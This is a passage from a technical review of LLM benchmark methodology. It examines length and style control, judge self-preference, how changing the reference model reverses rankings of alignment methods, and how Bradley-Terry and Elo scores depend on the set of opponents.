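Arena-Hard offers a broader correction, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced for the human votes on Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers divided by their sum,

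$$\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B},$$

and then rescales it. An answer of 500 tokens therefore counts as almost equal to one of 520, while 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The resulting model scores estimate how the models would compare if their styles were the same.

Length mattered most in the human votes, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, the next largest. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

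On Arena-Hard, style control changed both the order of the models and their standing against the reference:

| Model | Average tokens | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1,399 | 92.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 691 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 577 | 57.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4-0314 (reference) | 423 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 354 | 37.9 | 49.7 |

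o1-mini dropped from first place to fourth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. Gemma 2 27B went from beating the reference to losing to it. GPT-4-0613, one of the few models with shorter answers than the reference, went from a clear loss to a near tie.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, whereas this method estimates one effect for all of them. It can therefore correct the score of a model whose answers are always long, using the other models' answers to estimate how length affects the judge. However, it has to assume that length affects the judge equally whichever model wrote the answer.

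Both corrections can remove some real quality along with the effect of length, as LMSYS acknowledges. They use answers as the models happened to write them, and a feature such as step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. This is a particular concern on Arena-Hard, where most prompts are technical problems. LMSYS proposed randomised trials of length and formatting as a better test.

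### When the judge is related to the reference

In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the reference model. The project warns that an automatic judge may favour models fine-tuned on outputs from the judge's underlying model.

A judge's preference for a familiar style causes different problems depending on whether it favours the reference or one of the methods. Suppose the judge adds a fixed bonus to the log-odds of any answer in that style. If the reference gets the bonus, every other model's win rate falls, much as it would against a stronger reference, but any two methods stay in the same order on a single prompt. If one of the two methods gets the bonus, it gains on the other whatever the reference, so changing the reference wouldn't help. A judge related to the reference therefore mainly distorts claims about beating or matching the reference. Rankings of methods depend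 more on whether the judge is related to some of the methods and not to others.

Dubois and colleagues tested three judges on five models and found the same ranking each time. Their table's caption describes the scores as win rates against the judge, but GPT-4 Turbo scores exactly 50% with every judge, so it must have been the reference throughout, with only the judge changing.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus's win rate | Mistral Large's win rate | GPT-4-0613's win rate | GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate |
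|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

AlpacaEval's developers cite this result as a reason to worry less about self-preference than about length. But five models with such different scores are a weak test of self-preference. Mistral Large leads GPT-4-0613 by 2.5 points when the judge comes from OpenAI and by 7.7 or 11.2 points when it doesn't. This difference is consistent with the OpenAI judge favouring OpenAI's models, and it would be large enough to reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

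Such a bonus is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) instead compares different judges on the same answers. A judge from each of four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a bonus of 7.6 points.

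All four families showed a bonus, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Awuni and colleagues report that eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten are smaller than this, with a median of 1.09 points, though they stress that the two measures aren't the same. The bonus remained when they controlled for quality using human verdicts. It shrank by 61% when they controlled for how predictable the text was to each judge, so familiarity may explain much of it.

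Judges differ in whether they favour their own answers. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. On Arena-Hard prompts, *UDA* (2025) reports that judges rated their own answers from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

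Two methods trained from the same checkpoint belong to the same family, so most of a family bonus should cancel between them, unless one method's training data come from the judge's family. This could also explain the suspicious result that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute to length, because they fine-tuned on answers from a stronger model that was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which is also AlpacaEval's judge. Fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of Llama's answers brought no such gain, which counts against this explanation, but that run also made the answers more than 6,000 characters longer.

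None of these experiments on self-preference ranked the same models against different references. Awuni and colleagues come closest, since each family faces three opponents. When they left out one family's answers at a time, the average bonus ranged from 6.3 to 10.2 points, so its size may depend somewhat on the opponents. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that also handle images, found that references affect self-preference, but "reference" there seems to mean a model answer shown to the judge as a guide.

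Qwen3 235B is both a judge and one of the 22 references in the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. Researchers could use the released judgments to check whether the rankings Qwen produces as a judge change more than the other judges' do when its own answers become the reference.

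## Has changing the reference model reversed which alignment method looked better?

In several published tables, changing the reference model reverses which of two methods scores higher, but sampling error could explain most of these reversals. The papers don't count the reversals. The counts of reversed pairs and the gaps in standard errors below are new calculations from the published figures, and they assume the two models' errors are independent.

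### Eleven models from one SFT checkpoint

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate new loss functions for preference training. They trained a model with each function GPT-4 proposed as code, then gave GPT-4 the model's score on a chat benchmark before its next proposal. After about 100 attempts they kept seven functions, most with abbreviated names such as AQL and PADLL. The one they preferred, DiscoPOP, blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential loss.

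They compared the seven methods with three existing ones, DPO, KTO and SLiC. All ten models started from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint and trained on the same preference pairs with the same settings. The eleventh model was Hugging Face's official DPO model, which has the same starting point and training data as their own DPO run.

Lu and colleagues ran AlpacaEval 2.0 twice, once with GPT-4 (presumably GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's default) as the reference and once with the SFT checkpoint. The prompts and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, were the same both times, so only the reference changed. The table gives length-controlled win rates with the published standard errors.

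| Model | Against GPT-4 | Rank | Against the SFT checkpoint | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQFL | 15.55 ± 0.71 | 1 | 64.41 ± 0.34 | 2 |
| PADLL | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 2 | 64.14 ± 0.28 | 3 |
| DiscoPOP | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 3 | 65.18 ± 0.32 | 1 |
| DPO (official) | 14.73 ± 0.71 | 4 | 59.88 ± 0.41 | 7 |
| AQL | 13.63 ± 0.68 | 5 | 60.94 ± 0.36 | 6 |
| KTO | 13.58 ± 0.67 | 6 | 62.76 ± 0.31 | 5 |
| SLiC | 13.16 ± 0.69 | 7 | 59.67 ± 0.42 | 8 |
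| DPO (researchers' run) | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 8 | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 4 |
| CELL | 12.26 ± 0.61 | 9 | 57.48 ± 0.34 | 9 |
| DBAQL | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 10 | 54.40 ± 0.38 | 11 |
| PFL | 10.67 ± 0.57 | 11 | 56.14 ± 0.43 | 10 |

Changing the reference model from GPT-4 to the SFT checkpoint reverses the order of 10 of the 55 pairs, for a Kendall's tau of 0.64. The top model changes from AQFL to DiscoPOP. The researchers' DPO model has a lower win rate than the official DPO model, KTO, SLiC and AQL against GPT-4, but a higher one than all four against the SFT checkpoint.

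The next table lists the ten reversals, with each gap in percentage points and, in brackets, in standard errors.

| Ahead against GPT-4 | Ahead against the SFT checkpoint | Gap against GPT-4 | Gap against the SFT checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (official) | DPO (researchers' run) | 1.92 (2.0) | 3.46 (6.8) |
| DPO (official) | KTO | 1.15 (1.2) | 2.88 (5.6) |
| DPO (official) | AQL | 1.10 (1.1) | 1.06 (1.9) |
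| AQL | DPO (researchers' run) | 0.82 (0.9) | 2.40 (5.1) |
| KTO | DPO (researchers' run) | 0.77 (0.8) | 0.58 (1.3) |
| AQFL | DiscoPOP | 0.77 (0.8) | 0.77 (1.6) |
| DBAQL | PFL | 0.74 (0.9) | 1.74 (3.0) |
| SLiC | DPO (researchers' run) | 0.35 (0.4) | 3.67 (7.1) |
| PADLL | DiscoPOP | 0.11 (0.1) | 1.04 (2.4) |
| AQL | KTO | 0.05 (0.1) | 1.82 (3.8) |

With GPT-4 as the reference model, only the two DPO models are at least two standard errors apart. The models in the other nine pairs are at most 1.2 standard errors apart, so chance could easily have put them in the wrong order.

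The clearest reversal is therefore between two runs of one algorithm, so it can't show that a reference favours one method over another. It does suggest how much two runs of a method can differ, since the two DPO models are 1.9 points apart with GPT-4 as the reference, where all 11 models span only 4.9 points. Every other result in the table comes from a single model, so some of the gaps between methods may also be differences between runs. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses this by reporting the mean and standard deviation of three training runs for each method.

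### Doubts about the error bars

The published standard errors for length-controlled win rates against the SFT checkpoint are too small to be believable. For the researchers' DPO model, the standard error is 1.26 points for the ordinary win rate but 0.30 for the length-controlled one, and adjusting for length can't make 805 verdicts four times as precise.

A second experiment in the same paper, on summaries of 694 Reddit posts, suggests an explanation. Lu and colleagues left the instruction term out of the length-control regression, and all the length-controlled standard errors came out below 0.001. Without that term, and with the length difference set to zero, the regression predicts the same win probability for every prompt. If the software calculates standard errors from the spread of those predictions, they would be zero however uncertain the coefficients are. The standard errors in the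 main table probably leave out the same uncertainty.

If the standard errors of the length-controlled win rates are as large as those of the ordinary win rates, the two DPO models differ by 1.4 standard errors with GPT-4 as the reference and 1.9 with the SFT checkpoint, so neither gap is conclusive. The true error of each gap is probably somewhat smaller because both models were evaluated on the same prompts.

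This also weakens the paper's claim that DiscoPOP has a significant lead in length-controlled win rate against the SFT checkpoint. Even with the published figures, DiscoPOP leads AQFL on that measure by only 1.6 standard errors.

### Length control accounts for most of the changes

Ranked by ordinary win rate, the same 11 models fall in nearly the same order against both references. Only 3 of the 55 pairs change order, and PADLL comes first both times. The two DPO models still swap, but the gap between them is 0.5 standard errors against GPT-4 and 1.6 against the SFT checkpoint.

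Length control raises every model's score against GPT-4 by 0.7 to 2.7 points and lowers every score against the SFT checkpoint by 12 to 18 points. This is probably because preference training made the models' answers longer than the checkpoint's but shorter than GPT-4's. The correction varies enough between models to change their ranking. Against the SFT checkpoint, DBAQL leads PFL by 3.8 points before the correction and trails it by 1.7 afterwards.

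The summarization experiment shows the same pattern. It compared ten models against human-written summaries and against the SFT checkpoint, using the same judge and posts. Switching the reference changes the order of 8 of the 45 model pairs on ordinary win rates, and the gap in each of those pairs is less than two standard errors against both references. On length-controlled win rates, 18 pairs change order. SLiC rises from last against the human summaries to fifth against the checkpoint, while KTO falls from third to a tie for eighth.

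Ordinary win rates aren't more accurate just because they are stable across reference models. A judge biased toward long answers may rank the wordiest models highest against both references, and the two rankings would then agree because of that bias.

### Filtering and rewriting training data

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, studied how to make supervised fine-tuning data from web documents. A language model first writes an instruction that each document could answer. The researchers can then filter out poorly matched pairs, have another model rewrite the document as a better answer, or do both. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 51,200 examples of each kind and on existing datasets such as ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

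The first column of results comes from the original AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. The other columns come from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model and two different judges.

| Training data | Against text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-4 Turbo as judge, length-controlled | Claude 3 Opus as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
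| Filtering only | 87.42 | 11.90 | 16.71 | 9.63 | 17.66 |
| Rewriting only | 90.52 | 12.66 | 17.44 | 15.34 | 21.54 |
| Filtering and rewriting | 91.74 | 12.07 | 16.68 | 12.86 | 19.09 |
| Filtering and rewriting, 25,600 examples | 90.22 | 13.05 | 17.90 | 11.86 | 17.55 |
| ShareGPT | 88.56 | 11.62 | 18.42 | 9.81 | 19.14 |

Filtering and rewriting together ranked first against text-davinci-003, but rewriting alone beat the combination in all four AlpacaEval 2.0 columns. Someone building a dataset would draw opposite conclusions from the two evaluations about whether filtering is worth the effort.

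The change of reference isn't the only possible cause. The judge changed too, and two of the columns add length control. The answers may also have changed, because Nguyen and colleagues tried two wordings of the prompt and kept whichever gave the higher win rate.

Nguyen and colleagues report no standard errors. With 805 win-or-loss verdicts per model, the 1.2-point lead on the original benchmark would be about 0.9 standard errors. On ordinary win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, the reversed lead would be 0.4 standard errors with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 1.4 with Claude. They put little weight on the AlpacaEval 2.0 results because the scores are so close.

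They conclude that rewriting alone gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2.0 among models trained on equal amounts of data, but ShareGPT scored a point higher in the length-controlled column with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Whether more data helped also depended on the judge. Halving the filtered and rewritten data raised the win rate when GPT-4 Turbo judged and lowered it when Claude did, so at least that disagreement wasn't caused by the reference model.

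### Few reversals in Magpie

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MAGPIE*, found that an aligned model will write a plausible user request when given only the markers that open a user's turn. They had Llama 3 models produce requests this way, then answer them, and used the results as training data. They evaluated 16 versions of Llama 3 8B, trained on this data or on other public datasets, against both GPT-4 Turbo and the official Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the same prompts for both references.

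The two reference models gave almost the same ranking. Of 120 pairs, 5 changed order on length-controlled win rates (Kendall's tau of 0.92) and 3 on ordinary win rates (0.95). In those 3 pairs, none of the win-rate gaps exceeded 1.2 standard errors.

Much of this agreement is explained by the models' wide range of quality, which leaves few pairs close enough to swap ranks easily. Their ordinary win rates against GPT-4 Turbo range from 5% to 54%, while those of Lu and colleagues' models range from 8% to 14%.

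| Models compared | References | Pairs | Reversed on ordinary win rates | Reversed on length-controlled win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, chat | GPT-4; SFT checkpoint | 55 | 3 | 10 |
| Lu and colleagues, summaries | Human summaries; SFT checkpoint | 45 | 8 | 18 |
| Xu, Jiang and colleagues, chat | GPT-4 Turbo; Llama 3 8B Instruct | 120 | 3 | 5 |

Xu, Jiang and colleagues also trained three Qwen base models on their data. They compared each one with Alibaba's official chat version, both by the two models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo and head-to-head. All win rates in this table are length-controlled.

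| Base model | Official version against GPT-4 Turbo | Magpie version against GPT-4 Turbo | Magpie version against the official one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 3.91 | 3.48 | 56.66 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 5.89 | 9.10 | 68.09 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 14.75 | 15.10 | 46.28 |

For the smallest and largest models, the version that did better against GPT-4 Turbo lost the head-to-head comparison. The paper gives standard errors only for ordinary win rates. If those also apply here, the two gaps against GPT-4 Turbo are half a standard error or less, while the head-to-head results are 4.4 and 2.6 standard errors from 50%. Win rates against GPT-4 Turbo couldn't separate these models, especially the two that beat it less than 4% of the time. On ordinary win rates, the Magpie version is ahead in both kinds of comparison for all three base models.

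### Training a model not to lose to any opponent

Some alignment methods reject the idea of a fixed opponent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training a model to do as well as possible against its most difficult opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi,\pi')$$

Here $P(\pi,\pi')$ is the win rate of model $\pi$ against model $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a model. It wins at least half of its comparisons with any opponent, because if some model beat it, the other player would do better by switching to that model.

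A toy problem in *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) shows why a single reference is poorly suited to this aim. The problem has one prompt and three possible answers, A, B and C. The judge prefers B to A 90% of the time, C to B 90% of the time, and A to C 80% of the time. The Nash solution is to choose among A, B and C at random, with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Lowest win rate |
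|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 50% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Always answers B | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Always answers C | 20% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Nash solution | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For each reference answer, some model scores 30 or 40 points higher than the Nash solution, but that model loses badly to another answer. Single-reference evaluation favors the best response to that reference, while the goal of Nash training is the highest figure in the last column. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) distinguishes training methods in the same way. Identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO, trains a model to be the best response to one fixed model, while a Nash method trains a model to be one that no other can beat.

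A model's lowest win rate across all opponents can't be higher than its win rate against any one reference, but it may be much lower. A model that beats its SFT checkpoint 98% of the time could still lose to most of its competitors.

How much this matters depends on the judge. If its preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity on every prompt, the two aims coincide. Full cycles on single prompts were rare in the AlpacaEval data discussed earlier, so the toy problem exaggerates the conflict. The 50% guarantee applies only to the judge that defines the game. Many methods also add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues point out that the solution to the penalised game no longer has the guarantee.

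Researchers who work on Nash methods often publish round robins, which make it possible to check single-reference rankings against head-to-head results.

### What the pairwise tables show

Munos and colleagues compared 14 models that summarize Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. One model used conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains against a reward model, and most of the others used Nash methods. The best of these, Nash-MD with a mixing weight of 0.125, trained against an opponent that blended the current model with a little of the SFT checkpoint.

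With the SFT checkpoint as the reference, RLHF had the highest win rate, at 99.0%, and this Nash-MD model tied for sixth at 98.2%. But when the two were compared directly, the Nash-MD model beat RLHF 59.8% of the time, and it also beat all the other models. Under a Bradley-Terry model, their win rates against the checkpoint would imply that RLHF beats the Nash-MD model 64% of the time, but it did so only 40% of the time.

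Each figure comes from 2,000 fresh samples, so it is reasonable to treat the errors as independent. The head-to-head result is nearly nine standard errors from 50%, and RLHF's lead against the SFT checkpoint is 2.2 standard errors. This reversal has the strongest statistical support of those between different methods examined here. But RLHF's lead is a difference between about 20 losses and 36, and RLHF stands out partly because it had the highest of 13 scores, which makes a lucky result more likely.

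Munos and colleagues also trained a model solely to beat the SFT checkpoint. It had the lowest score against the checkpoint (94.3%) and lost to every other trained model. They suggest that it overfitted to this one opponent. However, it also had the lowest score against the checkpoint on its own training objective, where a true best response would have the highest. The training must therefore have fallen well short of its goal, so the result is weak evidence about the danger of optimizing against one reference. Saturation may have contributed to this shortfall, since a model that already wins almost every comparison gets little signal about how to improve.

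Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained Qwen2 1.5B with several methods and compared the results on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The judge was a preference model based on Llama 3 8B, which had also labelled the training data. INPO is an earlier Nash method, which they ran with large and small penalties. COMAL is their own method. Each column is a different reference:

| Model | SFT | DPO | IPO | Iterative IPO | INPO (large) | INPO (small) | COMAL |
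|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO (large penalty) | 77.0 | 69.8 | 67.8 | 51.8 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 44.8 |
| INPO (small penalty) | 73.7 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 53.8 | 50.0 | 48.7 |
| COMAL | 74.5 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 51.3 | 50.0 |

COMAL ranks first against six of the seven references, and INPO with the large penalty ranks first against the other one, the SFT checkpoint. Of the two INPO models, the one with the large penalty does better against the three weakest references, and the one with the small penalty does better against the other four.

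The head-to-head results are fairly clear. COMAL's win over INPO with the large penalty is 2.9 standard errors from 50%, and the small penalty's win over the large one is 2.2. The opposite results against the SFT checkpoint are weaker, at 1.2 and 1.6 standard errors. The order against the checkpoint may therefore be wrong by chance, although the steady change from weak to strong references is what we would expect if the order really depended on the reference model.

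Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, noticed a reversal in their own results. They trained Gemma 2 2B on safety-related prompts with six methods and used another fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B as the judge. Against the starting model, two checkpoints trained with magnetic preference optimization (MPO) had win rates of 71.9% and 70.2%, lower than the 72.8% and 72.9% of two Nash-MD checkpoints. But when these checkpoints were compared head-to-head, MPO won all four comparisons, with win rates of 50.8% to 53.6%.

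Zhou and colleagues call this behaviour non-transitive, but there is no cycle, because MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the starting model. The figures violate only strong stochastic transitivity. The table has no standard errors, and the four comparisons involve just one training run of each method, so they are weaker evidence than four independent wins. Zhou and colleagues also picked the two best checkpoints of each method by their win rate against the starting model, and a different reference might have led them to pick different checkpoints.

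### Likely causes of the reversals

These tables contain only averages, which narrow down the causes. Separating the causes with confidence would require the verdicts on each prompt.

- **Sampling noise** could account for nine of the ten length-controlled reversals among Lu and colleagues' chat models, because the models are so close against GPT-4. It could also account for all the reversals in ordinary win rates in that paper and in *Magpie*, and for the change in whether filtering helps. For the small Qwen models, saturation makes the noise worse.

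- **Length bias and its correction** probably contribute to many of the length-controlled reversals. Eight of the ten among the chat models disappear without the correction, as do both disagreements among the Qwen models. The reversal between the two DPO runs remains but shrinks, so the correction may have exaggerated a difference that was mostly noise.

- **Averaging over unlike prompts** is a plausible cause of the reversal between RLHF and Nash-MD. RLHF lost to the SFT checkpoint in only about 1% of comparisons, so the ranking against that reference depends on rare bad summaries. A model that writes fewer bad summaries but slightly worse typical ones would lead against the checkpoint and lose head-to-head. The same explanation would fit the INPO models, which change places as the reference gets stronger, and MPO and Nash-MD.

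- **An inconsistent judge** could also produce those last three results by violating strong stochastic transitivity on single prompts. None of the tables demonstrates this. The one from Munos and colleagues does contain a cycle, in which RLHF beats a self-play model, the self-play model beats one trained against an average of its past versions, and that model beats RLHF. But the winning margins are only 51.1%, 51.2% and 51.0%, each about one standard error from a tie.

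## Do Bradley-Terry and Elo scores remove the dependence on the reference?

Many leaderboards give each model its own score instead of a win rate against a named opponent. The score still summarizes results against particular opponents, so unless the Bradley-Terry model describes those results exactly, a different set of opponents can change the scores and the ranking.

### How the scores are calculated

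A Bradley-Terry fit looks for the scores that make the observed verdicts most likely. Let $W_{ij}$ be the number of times model $i$ beat model $j$, and let $n_{ij} = W_{ij} + W_{ji}$ be the number of times they met. The fit maximises the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{i \ne j} W_{ij}\,\ln \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the score of model $i$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta_i$ to zero gives a condition that holds for every model at the best fit:

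$$\sum_{j \ne i} W_{ij} = \sum_{j \ne i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j).$$

The left side is the model's actual number of wins, and the right side is the number its score predicts against the opponents it faced.

Arpad Elo's rating system, which he devised for chess, updates the ratings after each game instead of fitting all the games together. If $i$ plays $j$, the update is

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + k\,(S - p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}},$$

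where $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $p$ is the expected result. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. With $k = 32$, a win over an equally rated opponent earns 16 points, while a win that the ratings gave a 70% chance earns 9.6.

Both systems use the same curve on different scales. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, convert a Bradley-Terry score to the Elo scale with

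$$r_i = 1500 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta_i \approx 1500 + 173.7\,\beta_i.$$

A 70% win rate corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$, or about 147 Elo points. A 55% win rate corresponds to 35 Elo points and a 90% win rate to 382. Most "Elo scores" of language models are Bradley-Terry scores converted this way, including those in the round robin by Xu and colleagues.

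The 1500 in the formula is arbitrary. Only differences between scores enter the likelihood, so adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction. Software still has to fix the zero somewhere, and *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) sets one model's score to 0. People sometimes call this "anchoring" the scale, which can be confused with choosing the anchor, or reference model, of an evaluation. Fixing any one model's score at 1,000 points doesn't change the order of the models or the gaps between them, whereas comparing every model with a single reference model determines which data the scores are fitted to.

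### With one reference, the order stays the same

Suppose every comparison involves the reference $R$. Each other model then has only one opponent, and its condition reduces to $W_{iR} = n_{iR}\,\sigma(\beta_i - \beta_R)$. If $w_i$ is its win rate against $R$, the solution is

$$\beta_i = \beta_R + \ln\frac{w_i}{1 - w_i}.$$

The fitted score is the log-odds of a model's win rate against the reference. Log-odds rise with the win rate, so the scores rank the other models in the same order as the win rates. GPT-4's 23.6% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo becomes a rating 204 points below GPT-4 Turbo's, which adds no information. For the same reason, fitting Arena-Hard's Bradley-Terry scores without style control and converting them back into win rates returns the original weighted win rates.

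Converting win rates to Elo scores does not prevent two methods from switching rank when the reference changes. In the earlier example with coding and writing prompts, steady method A is about 217 Elo points ahead of uneven method B with the weak reference and about 162 points behind with the strong one.

The Bradley-Terry model has $M - 1$ score differences with which to fit the $M - 1$ win rates against the reference, where $M$ counts all the models, including the reference. It reproduces these win rates perfectly even when its assumptions are badly wrong, so the quality of the fit cannot reveal the problem. Saturation also remains, because a model that wins every comparison has an infinite score. If the software penalizes large scores to prevent this, the penalty largely determines the reported score.

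### A round robin averages over the pool

Now suppose every pair of models meets equally often. Dividing the condition by the common number of meetings, and adding one half to both sides for a model's imaginary games against itself, gives

$$\tfrac12 + \sum_{j \ne i} P(i,j) = \sum_{j} \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j).$$

The right side is the same increasing function of $\beta_i$ for every model, so a model with a higher average win rate has a higher score, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model fits the data. Tang and colleagues prove this and a slightly more general version, in which some models are compared more often than others but all face their opponents in the same proportions.

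A round robin ranks models by their average win rate over every reference in the pool. If the judge's preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, every reference gives the same order, and so does the average. Otherwise, the order can depend on the mix of opponents.

If methods A and B are compared in a round robin with eight other models, A beats B 52.2% of the time whether those eight are all as good as the weak reference or all as good as the strong one.

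| Other models in the pool | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Leader on the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weak, two strong | 67.2% | 56.3% | A, by about 100 points |
| Two weak, six strong | 33.3% | 37.5% | B, by about 40 points |

Both methods stayed the same, as did the verdicts between any two given models. B's excellent coding answers help it against the strong pool, just as they do against a single strong reference. A leaderboard that adds new frontier models and retires old ones moves gradually from the first row to the second.

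Gao and colleagues' rankings of 18 models allow a check on both derivations. They aggregated the same verdicts once with a Bradley-Terry fit and once with a plain win ratio, then measured each ranking's agreement with Chatbot Arena. In the round robin with win-or-loss verdicts, the two methods gave the same Kendall's tau for each of the 12 judges on both sets of prompts, as expected.

With GPT-4-0314 as the only reference, win ratios and Bradley-Terry scores gave slightly different results. For the four judges in the paper's main table, the gap in tau was no larger than reversing two of the 153 model pairs would produce. The likely reason is that GPT-4-0314 was also one of the 18 ranked models, and its win ratio is an average over 17 opponents, while every other model's comes from one. Suppose GPT-4-0314 wins 65% of the time on average, and a newer model beats it 55% of the time. The win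 ratio would rank GPT-4-0314 ahead of the newer model, and the Bradley-Terry fit would reverse them. The other 17 models should keep the same order relative to each other under both methods.

Five-point verdicts break the equality in the round robin as well, because Gao and colleagues count a strong preference as three times as many comparisons as a slight one. Two models of very different quality therefore get more comparisons than two similar ones. The gap reached nine pairs with Mixtral as the judge. With one reference, it reached 12 pairs even with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The derivation allows only the reference to move in the single-reference case, so either the reference, GPT-4-0314, moved a long way or the two methods counted the verdicts differently.

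### How much a round robin helped

Xu and colleagues tested the round robin they recommend by comparing its ranking of their 20 AlpacaEval models with Chatbot Arena's:

| Ranking | Tau without length control | Pairs ordered differently from Arena (of 190) | Tau with length control | Pairs ordered differently from Arena (of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, one reference | 0.632 | 35 | 0.821 | 17 |
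| Round robin | 0.684 | 30 | 0.863 | 13 |

The round robin corrected a net four or five pairs, and length control corrected 17 or 18. How verdicts were recorded also made some difference. Without length control, the round robin disagreed with Arena on 30 pairs when the fit used the judge's probabilities and on 32 when it used only wins and losses.

The Bradley-Terry fit can't explain the improvement, since every pair met equally often and average win rates would have given the same order. The set of opponents and the amount of data also changed. Each model had 19 opponents instead of one, and the researchers averaged four judgments per comparison, so some of the gain may come from lower noise. They also measured the gain against only one reference, GPT-4 Turbo. In the Arena-Hard experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the round robin beat the average single reference by at most 0.015 in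 agreement with human votes, so much of the 0.042 gain here may come from avoiding a poor reference.

### Uneven schedules

Outside a round robin, models meet some opponents more often than others, so their ratings can also depend on the schedule. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) analyzes Elo ratings after a very large number of games. For any fixed schedule that links all the players, exactly one set of ratings has an expected change of zero, and it is the Bradley-Terry fit to those games. But if the true log-odds don't add up the way the Bradley-Terry model requires, at least two schedules lead to different ratings.

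Their proof uses tree-shaped schedules, where only one chain of games connects any two players. The rating difference between two players is then the sum of the log-odds along that chain. In the data from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's 72% win rate against Claude 3 Opus puts them 164 points apart if they meet directly. If GPT-4o is the only link between them (50% and 68%), they are 131 points apart.

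An evaluation with one reference is a tree in which every chain passes through that reference. Changing the reference replaces one tree with another, so the effect described earlier is a special case of this theorem. Hamilton and colleagues call a violation of the theorem's condition "intransitivity", but it includes much more than cycles. The four cars in the earlier example have a stable order and still violate the condition.

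A wrong order can result too, even with unlimited data and a judge whose order is the same against every opponent. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players, numbered from best to worst. Player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone. The schedule, however, contains only four pairings:

| Pairing | Winner's win rate | Difference in Elo points |
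|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 99% | 798 |
| 2 beats 4 | 70% | 147 |
| 4 beats 5 | 51% | 7 |
| 3 beats 5 | 99% | 798 |

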